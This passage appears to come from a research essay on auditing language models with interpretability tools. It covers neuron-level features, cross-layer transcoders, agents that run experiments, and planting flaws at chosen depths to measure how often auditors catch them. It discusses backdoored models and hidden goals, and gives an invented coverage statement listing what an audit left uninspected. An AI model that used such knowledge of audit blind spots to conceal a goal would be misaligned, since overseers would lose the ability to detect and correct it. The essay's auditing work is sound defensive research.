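In a separate comparison, *MIB* found that dictionary features were no better than plain neurons for locating a concept. This made neurons an option again, after most of the field had abandoned them. Anthropic (2023) had concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs, and that conclusion was a large part of the case for dictionaries.

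A neuron in most recent models works like this, where x is the vector entering the MLP block:

a = silu(g · x) × (u · x)

output = a w

The lists g, u and w are fixed after training, and the function silu is close to zero when its input is well below zero. The activation a can be positive or negative, so the neuron pushes the residual stream along w or in the opposite direction. The neurons' outputs add up exactly to the block's output, so unlike a dictionary, they leave no reconstruction error where a concept could be missed.

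*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread the early evidence of tangled neurons. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "poles" (one sign of one neuron's activation) have a single main job, often with related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

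Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge might call those separate jobs. Cammarata added the figure partly because early readers wanted a number.

The companion paper has firmer measurements, though from one model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at every step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text.

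Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons write as well as what makes them fire. They read w with the Jacobian lens. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. The researchers also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and reported three findings:

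- A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.
- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

The 1% is compatible with a neuron that does unrelated jobs on different occasions, so it doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%.

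Within days, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raised an objection after holding 23 open models to the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, their rule kept about 18% of neurons, counting the expert that always runs. The post leaves the 90% claim for a later study.

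For an auditor, the number of neuron activations the model can't do without matters more than their share of the total. A thousand-token transcript in Gemma 3 27B would involve 286 million of them, too many for anyone to read unaided. Neuron descriptions, at least, are cheap to produce. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used an 8B model to write descriptions of all the neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000, and published them.

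The strongest case for using neurons in audits is that they can expose a flaw without its trigger. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version. Some of the models had backdoors, which cause misbehaviour only when a trigger is present, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. This method works at every layer and needs no dictionary, but it needs the base version. When used as monitors, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a trained classifier.

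Neurons cover only the MLP blocks, so they don't directly show which positions attention heads attend to. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the results apply to the labs' unpublished architectures. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models compress many concepts into the residual stream, but not into their neurons. If that is right, auditors have concentrated on the residual stream, where concepts are harder to separate.

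### Tools that span several layers

Multi-layer tools can join up a computation that single-layer tools split into parts. In the earlier example, a concept's direction comes 40% from layer 20, 30% from layer 30 and 30% from layer 50. Separate transcoders would show three weak features, and the auditor would have to notice that they belong together. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the concept as one feature that reads at layer 20 and writes to all three layers. The attention experiment by Jermyn and colleagues also suggests that multi-layer tools can join up computations in this way.

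However, the simpler picture can be wrong. Layer 30 might write its share only in response to layer 20's output, but the cross-layer transcoder could attribute both contributions directly to the feature at layer 20. If an auditor removed the output of layer 20's MLP block, the transcoder would predict that layer 30's contribution survives, but in the real model it would disappear. Researchers therefore need to confirm what these tools show by intervening on the model itself.

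Cross-layer transcoders also leave out attention. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to cover it in GPT-2 by replacing every layer with three kinds of transcoder. One is for where attention heads attend and uses about 10 to 20 features per token, another is for what the heads copy, and the third is for the MLP block. GPT-2 is small enough to attempt this in a blog post, but for the 80-layer example, a cross-layer transcoder for the MLP blocks alone would contain about 1.8 trillion parameters.

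The Jacobian lens needs only one square matrix per layer. For the same 80-layer model, that comes to 5.4 billion numbers, a sixteenth of what residual-stream dictionaries of 65,536 features would need. Reading many layers with it revealed the order of steps in Claude Sonnet 4.5's mental arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of activations with noisy readouts. It more reliably shows the intermediate results a model uses, and still needs only one matrix per layer.

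Anthropic's priorities have moved in this direction. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted from its long-term aim of breaking whole models into interpretable pieces towards work useful for safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic is therefore less likely to produce a complete inventory of a frontier model's features, although it did the most to develop the tools for making one.

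### AI agents as researchers

If staff time limits coverage more than computing does, AI agents could help by running the experiments. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of agents that proposes a hypothesis about a model, designs and runs an experiment, checks the result and tries again. The system draws ideas from a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and chooses from a library of 32 methods.

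In one case study, the agents asked how models distinguish facts from other people's beliefs. A model told that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles may wrongly repeat this as fact, or may answer New Jersey, the correct location, when asked what James believes. The agents ranked attention heads in Pythia-1B by importance and found one in layer 4 that was important for reporting someone else's belief. Switching it off cut accuracy on that task from 0.86 to 0.34. Switching off three other heads, in layers 7, 9 and 12, cut accuracy at stating the fact from 0.78 to 0.21.

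In this search, the agents looked across the network rather than only at a default layer, but they still chose models based on availability. They focused on Pythia and OLMo because the case study needed checkpoints from throughout training, and those families publish them.

The database could also bias the system toward the parts of the model that researchers already study. If most of the 13,000 studies read the middle of the residual stream, hypotheses drawn from them will tend to focus there too. The researchers found that removing the database made the system's hypotheses less diverse, which is evidence against this worry. But they measured diversity of knowledge, and a system could test varied ideas all at the same depth. Recording the layer and component of each experiment the agents run would settle the question with almost no extra work.

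### Planting flaws at known places

All these remedies increase the number of places an auditor reads. To learn whether they also make auditors more likely to find a problem, researchers would have to plant flaws at different depths and in different components, then count how many the auditors catch in each place.

Researchers can plant a flaw at a chosen place by training only part of the model, such as the attention weights of layers 1 to 10, and freezing the rest. A flaw planted at layer 10 can still leave a trace in every later layer, but one planted at layer 70 can't show up at layer 53 until it has changed the text that the model reads back. An audit at two thirds depth might therefore do well on early flaws and badly on late ones, and the test would measure the difference.

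The number of models needed is the main expense. If the true detection rate at one location is 80%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes about

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61 models.

Three depths and two components would need about 370 models. AuditBench has 56, and they differ in behaviour and training method but not in location.

Researchers already have the components for such a test. *LACUNA* controls where a model stores information, and the known circuit in *MIB* serves a similar purpose. The nearest result on detection comes from *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which used 20 models fine-tuned to hold one of five hidden concepts. Linear probes identified the concept about equally well at layers 9, 18 and 27. That is encouraging for auditors who read one layer, but the study did not control where training put the concept. The probes were also trained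 on labelled examples of the hidden concepts, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

### Saying what nobody inspected

Auditors can publish a coverage statement with almost no extra work. It lists what they read, which tool and prompts they used, and what they left out. Anthropic's system cards include some of this information. For example, the list of methods for Claude Mythos Preview gives the dictionary's depth, but not its size or the component it is applied to.

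*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that could be used for the detailed records behind such a statement. Each component gets an entry with fixed fields, including the concepts it responds to, related components and the settings for intervening on it. Software fills in the fields, and people can search them in ordinary language. On GPT-2 small, a search found five of seven attention heads already known to complete names. All the fields describe findings, so an audit would need to add one for whether anyone has examined the component.

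Here is what a statement might contain for the 80-layer model. All the details and numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Final release version; no earlier snapshots |
| Question | Does the model hide a goal from its developer? |
| Prompts | 5,000 English conversations, with two system prompts |
| Probes | Residual stream, all 80 layers, last token of the prompt and of the reply |
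| Dictionary | Residual stream, layer 50, every token of 500 conversations |
| Attribution patching | All heads and MLP blocks, 40 prompt pairs; exact patching of the top 30 components |
| Not inspected | Attention weights outside the top 30 components; individual neurons; written reasoning, except at layer 50; the dictionary's reconstruction error; other languages and system prompts |
| Planted flaws caught | Early third of the layers 40%, middle third 80%, last third 60% (61 models each) |
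| Allowance for natural flaws | 30% chance that none of the tools work on them |
| Result | Nothing found |

Giving detection rates by depth lets readers apply their own view of where problems are likely to be. The allowance for natural flaws lowers the rates to 28% for the early third of the model, 56% for the middle and 42% for the late third. If the chance of a hidden goal was 20% before an audit that found none, someone who expects such goals in the middle third should lower it to 10%, and someone who expects them in the early third should lower it to 15%. The second reader can also see from the statement which part of the model to ask about next.
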